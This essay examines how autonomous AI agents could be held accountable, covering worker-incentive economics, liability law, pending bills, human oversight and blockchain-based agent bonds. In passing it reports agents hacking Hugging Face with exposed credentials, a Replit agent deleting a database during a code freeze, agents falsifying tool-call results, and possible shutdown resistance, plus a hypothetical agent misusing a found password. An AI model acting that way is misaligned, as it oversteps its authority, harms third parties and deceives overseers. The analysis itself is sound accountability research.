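# Holding autonomous AI agents accountable: bonds, logs, insurance and reputation

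## What makes a human worker accountable

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model plans and takes actions through tools such as email, code or payments, with little human direction. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) treats January 2025 as a turning point because OpenAI then released Operator, an agent that could order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights by typing and clicking in a web browser. People now give such programs work that they used to give to employees and contractors. An employer can trust a bookkeeper partly because a bookkeeper who steals stands to lose a job, a reputation, the respect of colleagues, money and possibly liberty. An AI agent has none of these by default. Lawyers, economists and computer scientists have proposed substitutes, including money deposited in advance, insurance, logs that reveal any later tampering, public records of past conduct,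 and even assets held by the agent itself. How far these substitutes can work depends on what the human arrangements do and how they do it.

In political talk, "accountability" is a loose term, close to a compliment. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of European governance, likened it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition. He defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a manager, a court, an auditor or a professional body. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

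The strict version excludes merely publishing information, because nobody in particular has to examine it. It also excludes giving orders beforehand, because an order steers conduct without requiring anyone to answer for it later. An activity log that no one reads would fail Bovens's test, and so would a spending limit on a bank card, though both may be useful. For Bovens, reporting becomes accountability when consequences are possible, even if the forum never imposes them. He preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" partly because many consequences are informal, such as an official having to explain himself in front of television cameras. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

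### Acting on someone else's behalf

When one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, the principal mostly does not know what the agent is doing, and the two may want different things. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Lawyers focus on the agent's authority. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, start from the American Law Institute's restatement of the common law, under which an agent acts on the principal's behalf, is subject to the principal's control, and can change the principal's legal position towards third parties. For example, a bookkeeper with authority to order materials can commit the firm to paying for them.

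Suppose a small building firm gives an AI assistant access to its mailbox and bank account, and tells it to pay suppliers' invoices when they fall due. The firm is the principal. The provider is the company that builds or operates the assistant and offers it to the firm. The harness is the software that passes the AI model's requests to tools and returns the results. When the model requests a payment, the harness sends the request to the bank and returns the bank's confirmation to the model as text. Each running copy of the model is an instance. On a busy morning the provider may start a dozen instances, one for each supplier, and each ends when it has paid that supplier's invoices.

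Then an invoice for $10,000 arrives with a familiar supplier's logo and an unfamiliar account number. A careful bookkeeper would call the supplier. The assistant may pay it and tell the owner that everything is in order. Her instruction didn't cover this case, and instructions rarely do. Kolt illustrates the problem with a more ambitious assignment, taken from the technologist Mustafa Suleyman, in which an agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The assignment doesn't specify which ways of making money are off limits, when the agent should ask before acting, whether it may hand parts of the job to other agents, or who is liable for any harm.

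An owner who employs a human bookkeeper leaves the same gaps in her instructions and cannot watch him all day. Most bookkeepers do not steal, because they do not want to. Economists who study employment tend to ask what would stop a worker who lacked that decency.

### The deterrence condition

Their basic answer fits on one line. Let G be the gain from misconduct, p the chance of detection, and L the loss that follows detection. Misconduct does not pay when

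p × L ≥ G

Suppose the bookkeeper could divert $10,000 to himself, with a 20% chance of being caught. Then L must be at least $10,000 ÷ 0.20, or $50,000. Economists would say that he needs a stake of that size, meaning anything of value that he would lose if caught. The stake must be five times the theft because he would be caught only one time in five. It falls to $20,000 if the chance of being caught is 50%, and rises to $200,000 if the chance is 5%.

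The calculation assumes that the bookkeeper keeps the $10,000 even when the owner catches him. If she always recovered it, a further loss of $40,000 would be enough. The calculation also treats a one-in-five chance of losing $50,000 as equivalent to losing $10,000 for certain. This is a common convention in the literature. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, counted a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine as an expected punishment of $100. Real people may be more cautious or more reckless than this assumes. A stake also protects only against temptations up to a certain size. The same $50,000 will not protect a $30,000 payment unless the chance of detection rises to 60%.

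### What an employee stands to lose

A job is a stake only if the worker would be worse off without it. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) models the labour market on this basis. If every firm pays the going wage and anyone can find work at once, a dismissed worker moves to an identical job and loses nothing. A firm that cannot easily observe effort therefore pays somewhat more than the going wage, to make its jobs worth keeping. Other firms do the same, so its jobs no longer pay more than theirs, but at higher wages they all hire fewer people, and a dismissed worker then risks unemployment. In line with the deterrence condition, a worker in the model works properly if the chance of detection, times the difference in value between having the job and being unemployed, is at least as large as what he gains by shirking.

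If the bookkeeper discounts the future at 10% a year, a permanent wage premium of $5,000 a year is as large a stake as $50,000 in cash ($5,000 ÷ 0.10).

It is fragile, though, because the premium is worth that much only to someone who expects to stay. Suppose the worker also has a 10% chance each year of leaving for some unrelated reason. Shapiro and Stiglitz's rule for valuing a job divides the premium by the discount rate plus the chance of leaving, which is 0.20 here. The premium is then worth only $25,000, so the owner has to pay twice the premium to deter him as much as before. Someone who is about to leave has little reason to behave. Generous unemployment benefits also weaken the threat of dismissal because a fired worker loses less. Moving costs, a long job search, and skills useful only to the present employer strengthen it.

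A premium costs the owner $5,000 every year, even for a man who would never have stolen. A bond looks much cheaper, because the worker deposits the money in advance and gets it back unless misconduct is proven. The classic paper on the subject, *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974), considers officials who might take bribes. It sets their pay high enough that what they would lose by dismissal, multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds the bribe. The government can recover the expense by charging officials an entrance fee, which works as a bond. A pension that the official forfeits on dismissal serves the same purpose near the end of a career, when little future salary remains to lose.

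Yet hardly any employer asks for a bond. The San Francisco Chronicle reported it as news when trainee flight attendants paid the airline TWA between $250 and $1,000 for a training course. *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?* (Akerlof and Katz, 1986) uses this example to show how rare such payments are. One obstacle is that many workers do not have $50,000, and lending it to them helps little if they can escape the debt through bankruptcy.

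Shapiro and Stiglitz thought it a more fundamental difficulty that the employer both keeps the forfeited money and decides whether the worker has misbehaved, and so profits from a false accusation. Outsiders can seldom check, because they see even less of the work than the employer does. Akerlof and Katz worried less about this. They pointed to evidence that firms with repeat business often treat customers and pensioners better than the law requires, presumably to protect their reputations. But job applicants often know nothing of an employer's record, as Shapiro and Stiglitz had observed, and cannot easily tell a fair dismissal from an unfair one. The dispute is about who should hold the money and who should rule on the facts, and it arises with any bond, whoever posts it.

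Deferred pay is an implicit bond. A firm can pay junior staff less than they produce and senior staff more. The unpaid part accumulates in what Akerlof and Katz call a "trust fund", which a worker loses on dismissal. A worker tempted to shirk weighs the gain against the fund, including interest, multiplied by the chance of being caught. Akerlof and Katz object that the fund starts empty. If the building firm held back $5,000 a year, the fund would take ten years to reach $50,000, ignoring interest, and until then a $10,000 theft would still be worth the risk to the bookkeeper. They find that in a range of cases the firm does better to pay a premium from the start. A firm that can vary its monitoring should watch new workers closely, and less closely as the fund grows.

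Reputation can hold a worker accountable without a deposit. In *Managerial Incentive Problems*, Holmstrom (1999) modelled a manager whose pay depends on how able employers think he is. They can't measure his ability directly, so they judge it from his results, which also depend on effort and luck. Extra effort this year therefore makes him look more able and raises his future wages. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, so he doesn't fool them, but he still has to keep it up because they would take weaker results as a sign of lower ability.

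This incentive lasts only while employers are still learning about a worker's ability. In Holmstrom's model it is normally strongest at the start of a career and fades as the record lengthens. It eventually disappears if ability never changes, and settles at a steady level if ability keeps shifting. Reputation is therefore strongest in the years when deferred pay is weakest. The economist Eugene Fama had argued that concern for reputation would often make explicit incentive contracts unnecessary. Holmstrom found this true only under narrow assumptions, and showed that career concerns can also do harm by giving a manager different risk preferences from the firm's. Reputation works only if past results help predict future ones and the record stays with the person. A worker who could drop his name and start afresh, a move known as whitewashing, would escape the incentive.

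It is harder to put a monetary value on the disapproval of colleagues. Bovens describes professional bodies that set codes of practice and enforce them through peer review. In medicine, a disciplinary tribunal tries to establish how far an individual physician's performance met the profession's standards. Even without a tribunal, it is uncomfortable to face colleagues who know what you did.

Colleagues can also help one another cheat. Akerlof and Katz retell a case from Gerald Mars's study of workplace cheating among dockers in St. John's, Newfoundland. One team dropped two crates of men's suits and made it look like an accident. In the shed, a fork-lift driver stacked other cargo to block the superintendent's view, leaving a space in the stack where the men could try the suits on. The dockers wore thirteen suits out under their own clothes. Each man presumably cared what his workmates thought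 of him, and they expected him to help.

A court can punish a thief more severely than an employer can, by fining him, ordering him to repay the victim, or sending him to prison. Prison matters most for people who are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay for the harm they cause, and it is the only one of these penalties that a court cannot impose on a company. Courts also require stronger proof than an employer needs to dismiss someone it no longer trusts, so a conviction, though a much heavier penalty, may be less likely than dismissal.

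These losses tend to come together. If the theft is discovered, the bookkeeper may lose his premium, part of his pension, his reference and his friends at work, so the total can reach $50,000 even if no single loss does. But all of these losses depend on p, the chance that the theft is detected. If nobody detects it, he keeps his job, pension and reputation as well as the $10,000.

### The four jobs of accountability

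Holding someone to account can serve selection, which means deciding whom to trust next, as well as deterrence. When the building firm dismisses a dishonest bookkeeper, it may discourage his successor from dishonesty, and it also ends his access to the bank account. Economic models separate the two purposes. Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that all workers are identical, so the dismissed man is no worse than his replacement, and dismissing him serves only to keep the threat credible. In Holmstrom's model, employers revise their opinion of the manager and pay him accordingly. This gives him an incentive to work without any threat, as a by-product of their learning.

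Accountability also brings facts to light. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, whose account of the concept begins with "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" and ends with sanctions. An inquiry can be worth holding even if nobody is punished. For example, the owner may learn that anyone can change a supplier's bank details by email, and put a stop to it.

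Finding the facts can be the hard part of holding someone accountable. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people handle a decision in a large organisation that outsiders struggle to tell who contributed what. Several parties also contributed to the payment of the forged invoice. A stranger wrote it, the model treated it as genuine, the harness passed the payment on without a check, the provider had designed both the model and the harness, and the owner had given the assistant access to the account.

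The remaining purpose of accountability is to compensate victims for their losses. Prison may deter wrongdoing, but it doesn't compensate anyone. Whether a forfeited bond does depends on who receives the money. An insurer may repay the victim in full without the culprit suffering any consequence.

So the owner of the building firm wants to know whether she can get her $10,000 back and from whom, why the payment went through, and whether to let the assistant pay next month's invoices. These questions are separate from each other and from whether the prospect of a penalty affects what the program does. She could get a refund and a full explanation and still not know whether it does.

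### How AI agents differ from employees

An AI agent differs from a bookkeeper in ways that affect accountability. A provider can run thousands of copies of one model at once, whereas the bookkeeper is one person with one career. Agents often have no memory between sessions unless the harness stores notes and feeds them back in. They also own nothing by default. The assistant spends the building firm's money and earns no salary or pension.

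An AI agent's makers can also alter it by retraining the model, rewriting its standing instructions or changing the tools its harness provides. Starting from this fact, Desai and Riedl regard AI agents as fundamentally software, and would prefer to restrain them through software design and model training than through incentives and penalties made for people.

Finally, a provider can record an agent's actions in order, including each message it reads and each payment it requests, and replay them later. No employer could keep as full a record of a person's actions. Desai and Riedl think software may be easier to monitor than people, but Kolt doubts that monitoring will be effective against agents that act at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret.

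## The view that only people and companies can answer for an agent

An AI assistant has no job or pension to lose, so one response is to hold people responsible for what it does instead. Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, took this position years before companies sold today's kind of AI agents. In *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), he wrote that the first problem is how to divide rights and responsibilities among people when a machine injures someone or makes something valuable. Isaac Asimov had imagined three laws programmed into every robot, but Balkin argued in *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2016) that the real "laws of robotics" should govern the people who use robots. He used the term "homunculus fallacy" for the belief that a little person with good or bad intentions sits inside the program.

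He later developed the argument with a Yale colleague in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024). They describe AI programs as technologies that some people use and that affect other people, so the responsible party is always a person or an organisation of people. They conclude that nobody should owe a lighter duty of care because a program did the work in place of an employee. The building firm has to pay for timber whether its bookkeeper or the assistant orders it.

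Many laws depend on what someone intended, and Ayres and Balkin argue that present AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. An American politician who sues for defamation, for example, must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Judges adopted that test so that honest people would not be afraid to speak. Ayres and Balkin think a program has no comparable freedom to protect. They propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and ask whether the people who designed, hosted or used it took reasonable care.

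A court can do all this without deciding whether an AI agent is a legal person. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, separate legal status from the attribution of conduct and conclude that attribution achieves the practical results that advocates of AI personhood want. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the economist Shruti Rajagopalan notes that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, and that each has acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. She sees the reverse with AI agents, which act without any legal status and sometimes without an identifiable human behind them.

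### The case against punishing the agent

Kolt reviews the penalties that restrain human agents and doubts that any of them would work well on AI agents. He argues that AI agents do not value money or freedom by default and may not care about their reputation. He relies on the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". On their account, a penalty deters a robot only if someone has programmed the robot to include it in its calculations.

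Kolt thinks this may become technically possible, but warns against it. An assistant that cared about its own bank balance would have a reason to favour itself whenever it handled the building firm's money. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who observed that programmers would then have created the conflict of interest that agency law exists to manage. An agent that valued its freedom would be worse, because it would have a reason to resist shutdown, which is one of the main ways to stop an agent that is doing harm.

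This argument is about what developers should build, and it is weaker as a description of what they will get. Kolt himself cites research suggesting that resistance to shutdown could arise even if nobody designs an agent to want its freedom. He also cites the legal scholar Lawrence Solum's older reply that corporations raise a similar difficulty. A corporation feels nothing when a court fines it, but fines work, to the extent that they do, because the people who own and run it lose money. The assistant has no people inside it who could lose money, but its provider does.

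Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong failure, because human agents tend to do harm through disloyalty and AI agents through incompetence, particularly on tasks unlike those in their training data. The assistant paid the forged invoice because it mistook it for a real one. This argument is only partly convincing, since penalties also make people more careful, and a bookkeeper who fears for his job will phone to check an invoice. But the provider can get the same result by programming the harness to hold any payment to a new account number until somebody confirms it. If an agent's conduct depends on design and testing in this way, whoever designs and tests the agent should face the threat of penalties. Providers care about money, and Kolt notes an argument by Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira that providers may also be highly sensitive to reputation and could train their agents to take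 account of it.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose that providers build AI agents for high-stakes settings, such as government, that rigorously comply with core parts of constitutional and criminal law and refuse when a principal asks for something illegal. Earlier scholars tended to imagine programmers translating a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think current models can read statutes as written and reason about them, so developers can train agents on the same laws that bind people. Such an agent has to judge whether an action would be illegal before taking it, and its developer has to test whether it still refuses when the principal insists.

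They disagree with Balkin on one point. They observe that modern law has always aimed its commands at human beings, and they would let it place duties on AI agents too, without giving them rights. The agent would obey because its makers built it to, so someone would still have to require the makers to build it that way. The proposal also wouldn't have saved the building firm's $10,000, because paying a forged invoice isn't a crime for the person who pays, and even a fully law-abiding assistant could have done it.

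### From the injured party back to the model

In a different hypothetical mishap, the assistant tries to check a questionable invoice. It finds a password in an old email, logs in to the supplier's accounting system and corrupts the records there. The supplier spends $40,000 restoring them.

On the view that only people and companies can answer for an agent, the supplier now claims against the building firm, the provider or both, and one of them pays. The provider, having paid or expecting to pay next time, retrains the model, changes the harness so that the assistant won't use passwords found in emails, or withdraws the assistant. None of this requires the model to fear anything. A correction can reach every customer at once because all the copies share a model and a harness, whereas dismissing one bookkeeper doesn't change how bookkeepers at other firms work.

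The supplier has several legal routes. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The doctrine fits AI agents awkwardly because it assumes that a person committed the wrong. The law firm Dickinson Wright explains in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that the American restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, and concludes that a business can't defend itself by claiming its agent acted outside the course of its work. Kolt warns that applying agency law too literally could let a business reduce its liability by supervising its AI agent less, because a principal's liability usually depends on how much control it has over the agent.

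Courts have so far been unreceptive to the argument that software is legally separate from the company using it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its website chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own wrong answer to a passenger. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for the answer. Dickinson Wright expects American courts to agree with the tribunal, but the ruling came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and does not bind them.

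To prove negligence, the supplier must show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. The restatement makes a principal liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent, and Kolt suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. The building firm may have been careless in giving the assistant access to a mailbox full of passwords, and the provider may have been careless in releasing the assistant without testing what it does with them.

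Product liability depends on whether the product was defective. Ayres and Balkin favour a test that weighs the risks of a design against its usefulness. One company may train a model, a second adapt it and a third offer it to customers. Ayres and Balkin would give each a duty that matches its role, as with companies that supply parts of a finished product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward but did not find the chatbot defective. According to Senator Josh Hawley's office, a bill called the AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products for such claims.

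The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely, the court must presume one unless the company shows otherwise. The manufacturer is also liable for defects that its later updates introduce, and it can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

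These changes help people injured by AI-controlled machines a great deal, but they do little for either business in these examples. The directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes, as well as purely financial loss, so it covers neither the supplier's accounting records nor the building firm's $10,000.

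The least tested step is whether payment leads a company to change its agents. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has since sued the company under California's computer fraud law. Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI, in its defence, points out that it slowed development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. So a provider can restrict its agents quickly after an incident, but no court had ordered OpenAI to pay anybody, and bad publicity or its own alarm could explain the decision just as well as the prospect of damages. Florida's attorney general wants a court to intervene more directly, by stopping OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved.

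### Where the penalty gets lost

A provider's contract with its customer may limit its liability to a small sum. Business software contracts commonly cap the seller's total liability at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. If the building firm pays $200 a month for its assistant, it can recover at most $2,400 of its $10,000 loss.

The cap also affects which problems the provider has a financial reason to fix. Suppose forged invoices cost 200 of the provider's customers $10,000 each in a year, or $2 million in total, and that a check on changed account numbers would prevent all these losses at a cost of $1 million. A provider that had to repay the losses in full would install the check. Under the cap it owes at most $480,000, so it saves money by leaving the check out, unless it expects to lose enough customers as a result.

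Some terms go further. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* (2026) describes an update, due to take effect on 30 October 2026, that makes business customers "solely responsible" for the risks of Meta's AI features. Separate terms require customers to indemnify Meta (cover its losses and legal fees) for claims arising from their use of its AI business agents. OpenAI revised the terms of its new ChatGPT Business Hub on 18 November after lawyers objected. According to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*, the new version still releases the company from certain claims, now limited to those arising from a customer's own AI agent. The general approach predates agents, as OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) already made customers responsible for all activity under their accounts.

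The supplier in the password example never agreed to any such terms and can still sue the provider. But if the building firm has promised an indemnity, the provider can demand that the firm cover the cost. The firm cannot retrain the model and may not have $40,000 unless it is insured. National Law Review likewise objects that Meta's terms put the cost on the customer, who sees the least of how the model behaves. It adds that whether a court would enforce an indemnity depends on the wording, the claim and the applicable law.

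Providers have some reason not to cover every loss. A company that sells the same assistant to thousands of firms doesn't know which of them will connect it to a bank account with $500,000 in it. The owner does know, and could require a second approval for large payments. If the provider had to cover every loss, it would charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones. Kolt asks who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it, which is a more useful criterion than the one in the contracts. By that standard, the owner is partly responsible for the harm from the forged invoice, while the provider is mostly responsible for the harm from the stolen login, because only the provider could have tested for that failure across thousands of trial runs.

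Bovens's problem of many hands will often arise in court too. Dickinson Wright points out that the parties may include an employee who started the agent without the legal or IT department knowing. Each party can point to a decision that another made. The building firm can say that it never told the assistant to log in anywhere, and the provider can say that it never put the password in the mailbox.

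An agent may also do something that nobody foresaw. Balkin wrote in 2015 that the behaviour of AI systems is "emergent" and may not be predictable, and negligence law usually covers only foreseeable harm. Kolt questions whether that limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. Much depends on how precisely a court describes the event. No one could have predicted that this assistant would enter that supplier's accounts on a particular Tuesday. It is much easier to predict that an agent with a difficult task might use a password it came across, now that OpenAI has told dozens of outside organisations about its agents' intrusions, some of which involved exposed credentials. Each disclosure makes it harder to argue that later incidents of the same kind were unforeseeable.

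Under strict liability, which Ayres and Balkin list among the possible standards, claimants would not have to show that anyone was careless. Other scholars think human liability will leave gaps under any standard, and propose that agents hold their own assets.

### Taking away the excuse

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The provider can still present evidence that its product didn't cause the damage, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the building firm was at fault. Utah passed a narrower rule in 2024 for consumer protection cases.

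A federal bill would go further, but only for hacking. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The existing statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and a company that didn't know what its agent was doing is unlikely to have intended that.

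The bill addresses this gap by making both operators and developers liable, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Operators would be liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either group.

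The test for developers is close to what Ayres and Balkin recommend, since it depends on what a reasonable company would have known and done. It is a demanding standard for a criminal offence, because a developer could be guilty without having known anything. The test for operators is harder to interpret. Recklessness normally means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, but MeriTalk describes the agent as the reckless one. In a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley instead applies the term to how companies design agents and how users deploy them. That version makes more sense, because it concerns a decision that a person took. Under it, the owner of the building firm would probably be safe after the password incident, unless she had seen the assistant do something similar before, while the provider would be at greater risk.

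Hawley defends the bill as a deterrent. He told a Senate hearing that companies might "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their agents if they knew they would be liable for what the agents do. Murphy wants the heads of large AI companies to face prison. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the senators had introduced the bill. Congress had not passed it when Dickinson Wright described it on 9 November, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the present session of Congress ends on 3 January 2027. President Trump has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation. Even if he signed the bill, it would not cover an agent that pays a forged invoice, because the agent hacks nobody.

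### Naming a human manager

A business can also decide in advance who will answer for each agent, which would provide the officeholder Rajagopalan says is missing. Some providers already require something similar. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy requires customers who use its models for high-risk health, legal or financial work to have a person with the authority to review and change the model's recommendations.

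How much such a person can do depends on which of the agent's actions she sees before they take effect. Say the building firm makes its office manager responsible for the assistant. If a dozen instances are running on a busy morning and each acts every five seconds, they take 144 actions a minute. She can't read that many, let alone judge them. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the Senate hearing that the speed and volume of agents' activity often make detailed human supervision impossible. Companies therefore use AI systems to watch other AI systems, as Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. Kolt quotes Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on a further difficulty, which is that people have to check systems built to outperform people.

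She can do much more if the harness pauses for her approval at the right moments. Perhaps three payments a week go to an account number the firm has never used. If the harness holds each of these until she phones the supplier, she will probably catch the forged invoice. She needs the phone number from the firm's own files, because the one on the invoice may be the forger's. She also needs ten minutes and an employer who won't complain about late payments. If she also has to approve 300 routine payments a day, she will soon approve everything without checking.

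Without these conditions, the manager may serve mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this position, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A person in this position bears responsibility when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it.

The death of Elaine Herzberg shows that a company and a person can share fault. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed her as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. But the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and the investigators put her inattention first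 among the causes. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez, who was at fault, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was the only person a court punished, although the design relied on a bored human as the last safeguard.

A penalty can only influence decisions that the manager makes. The office manager doesn't decide how the assistant reads an invoice, so threatening her won't make it read invoices better. Somebody at the firm did decide whether to connect it to the bank account, how much it could spend without approval, and whether to keep using it after the first odd payment. If the owner made those decisions, she named the wrong person when she wrote the office manager's name on the form.

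## The view that providers should post a bond

Every legal route to compensation starts after the damage, and may leave the owner of the building firm with only part of her $10,000. Some computer scientists would rather have the provider set money aside before its agent starts work, on terms that fix when the customer receives it. She may know this from her own trade, where clients often ask a contractor for a performance bond, which pays them if the contractor doesn't finish the job.

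*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database in July 2025. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Replit's chief executive publicly promised a refund, but the customer had only the executive's goodwill to rely on. The paper adds that a customer may need logs held by the provider to prove a claim. The agent's own account is no more reliable, since METR found agents altering the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed after the Hugging Face attack.

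A bond doesn't depend on the provider's goodwill, because the provider has already handed over the money. But it doesn't settle who should hold the money or who should decide when to release it, a concern Shapiro and Stiglitz had about bonds for workers. A customer who held the provider's bond would profit from false accusations, and a provider that kept the money in its own account could refuse to pay. Many of the mechanisms in the recent proposals are meant to prevent either party from holding the money or deciding when to release it.

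### From promise to payout

Verifiable agent insurance is a bond, despite its name. The provider deposits its own money and loses part of it when its agent breaks a specified rule, a penalty known as slashing. No insurer takes on the risk or charges a premium. A smart contract holds the deposit in escrow. Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep and no single party can rewrite.

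Suppose the provider of the building firm's assistant promises that the assistant will never pay an account number missing from the firm's approved list. The provider registers a rule that a program can check, the settings for that rule (the payment tool and the list), the payout for a violation, and a reserve that funds the payouts. The reserve must cover at least one payout, and all sessions under the promise share it. In the paper's example, an email assistant has a payout of 0.1 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and a reserve of 1 ether, enough for ten claims. The provider can't quietly weaken the promise afterwards, because any change to the rule or its settings requires a new promise. This requirement also makes it inconvenient to add a supplier to the list.

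A recorder built into the harness then logs each tool call, with its inputs and result, and each user approval. An approval covers one exact action, so permission to email Alice doesn't extend to a changed message or another recipient. These records make up the execution trace. The trace stays with the provider because it may contain private data, but the provider has an incentive to alter it.

The safeguard is a kind of fingerprint called a hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, changing a single digit produces a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to construct another file that matches. After each new record, the recorder computes a new hash from the previous hash and the new record, so the latest hash depends on every record so far and on their order.

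The recorder signs this fingerprint, together with the session's identifier and the number of records, using a secret digital key created for the session. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, which the provider put on the blockchain before the session began. The recorder sends the signed bundle, called a checkpoint, to the user's software, which keeps it. If the provider later removes the fortieth record, the remaining trace no longer produces the fingerprint in the user's checkpoint.

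A provider might also run a payment and never record it. To prevent this, the recorder signs an announcement of each tool call and lets the call go ahead only after the user's software has checked and stored the announcement. For users who keep no checkpoints, the recorder also posts fingerprints to the blockchain, by default after ten new records or thirty seconds, and again when the session closes.

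The periodic postings protect users less well. In a trial on Base, a network built on top of Ethereum, Hua and colleagues had an agent write a file outside its permitted folder and had the provider delete the record before posting any fingerprint. The user's claim failed without a signed checkpoint and succeeded with one.

To make a claim, the owner files a challenge that names the session and the promise, attaches her newest checkpoint, and deposits a bond of her own. The escrow sets aside the payout. The provider has three days to send the trace to an independent verifier, who recomputes the fingerprints and runs the rule. If the assistant broke the promise, the owner gets the payout and her bond back. If it didn't, the provider keeps her bond. This is meant to discourage baseless claims filed in the hope that the provider won't respond. She can collect only once per session for each promise.

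The owner also wins if the provider sends no trace, or one that doesn't match the fingerprints. Otherwise a provider could defeat any claim by losing the file. A payout therefore doesn't prove the assistant did anything wrong, and an owner deciding whether to use it again would want to know whether it did or the provider failed to produce a matching trace.

The time limit may cause more trouble. She normally has thirty days from the end of the session to file a challenge. If the forger copied a genuine invoice, she may not hear of the fraud until the real supplier chases her for payment, which could easily take longer. Running the system adds little delay or expense. Recording adds less than 80 milliseconds to each tool call, blockchain fees come to less than one cent per session, and filing a challenge costs about half a cent on top of the bond.

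### What the design takes for granted

The verifier can apply only objective rules. In Hua and colleagues' examples, a program can check "never send money to account 183509" but not "never send money to people I don't like".

They also assume that the verifier is honest and prompt. In their version, the verifier is a neutral third party, although they suggest that the provider could instead supply a cryptographic proof that it had checked the trace correctly. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, propose a different system, Recourse, in which a well-documented claim succeeds unless someone stakes money to dispute it within a set period, which anyone may do. If both sides stake the same amount and checking costs almost nothing, a dispute is worth the risk only to someone who thinks the claim is more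 likely false than true. When the simulated claimants exaggerated and nobody disputed their claims, uncompensated losses rose to about five times their normal level.

Neither system obviously needs a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared Recourse with an ordinary escrow account run by one company under the same payout rule, and both reduced losses by exactly the same amount. Both left about half as much uncompensated harm as a system that only checked permissions and repaired what it could. The blockchain protects against a custodian that refuses to pay or hides its records. That protection may matter a great deal between strangers in different countries, but much less to a building firm that would trust a bank to hold the money.

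The assumption I'd expect a sceptical customer to question is the recorder.

 

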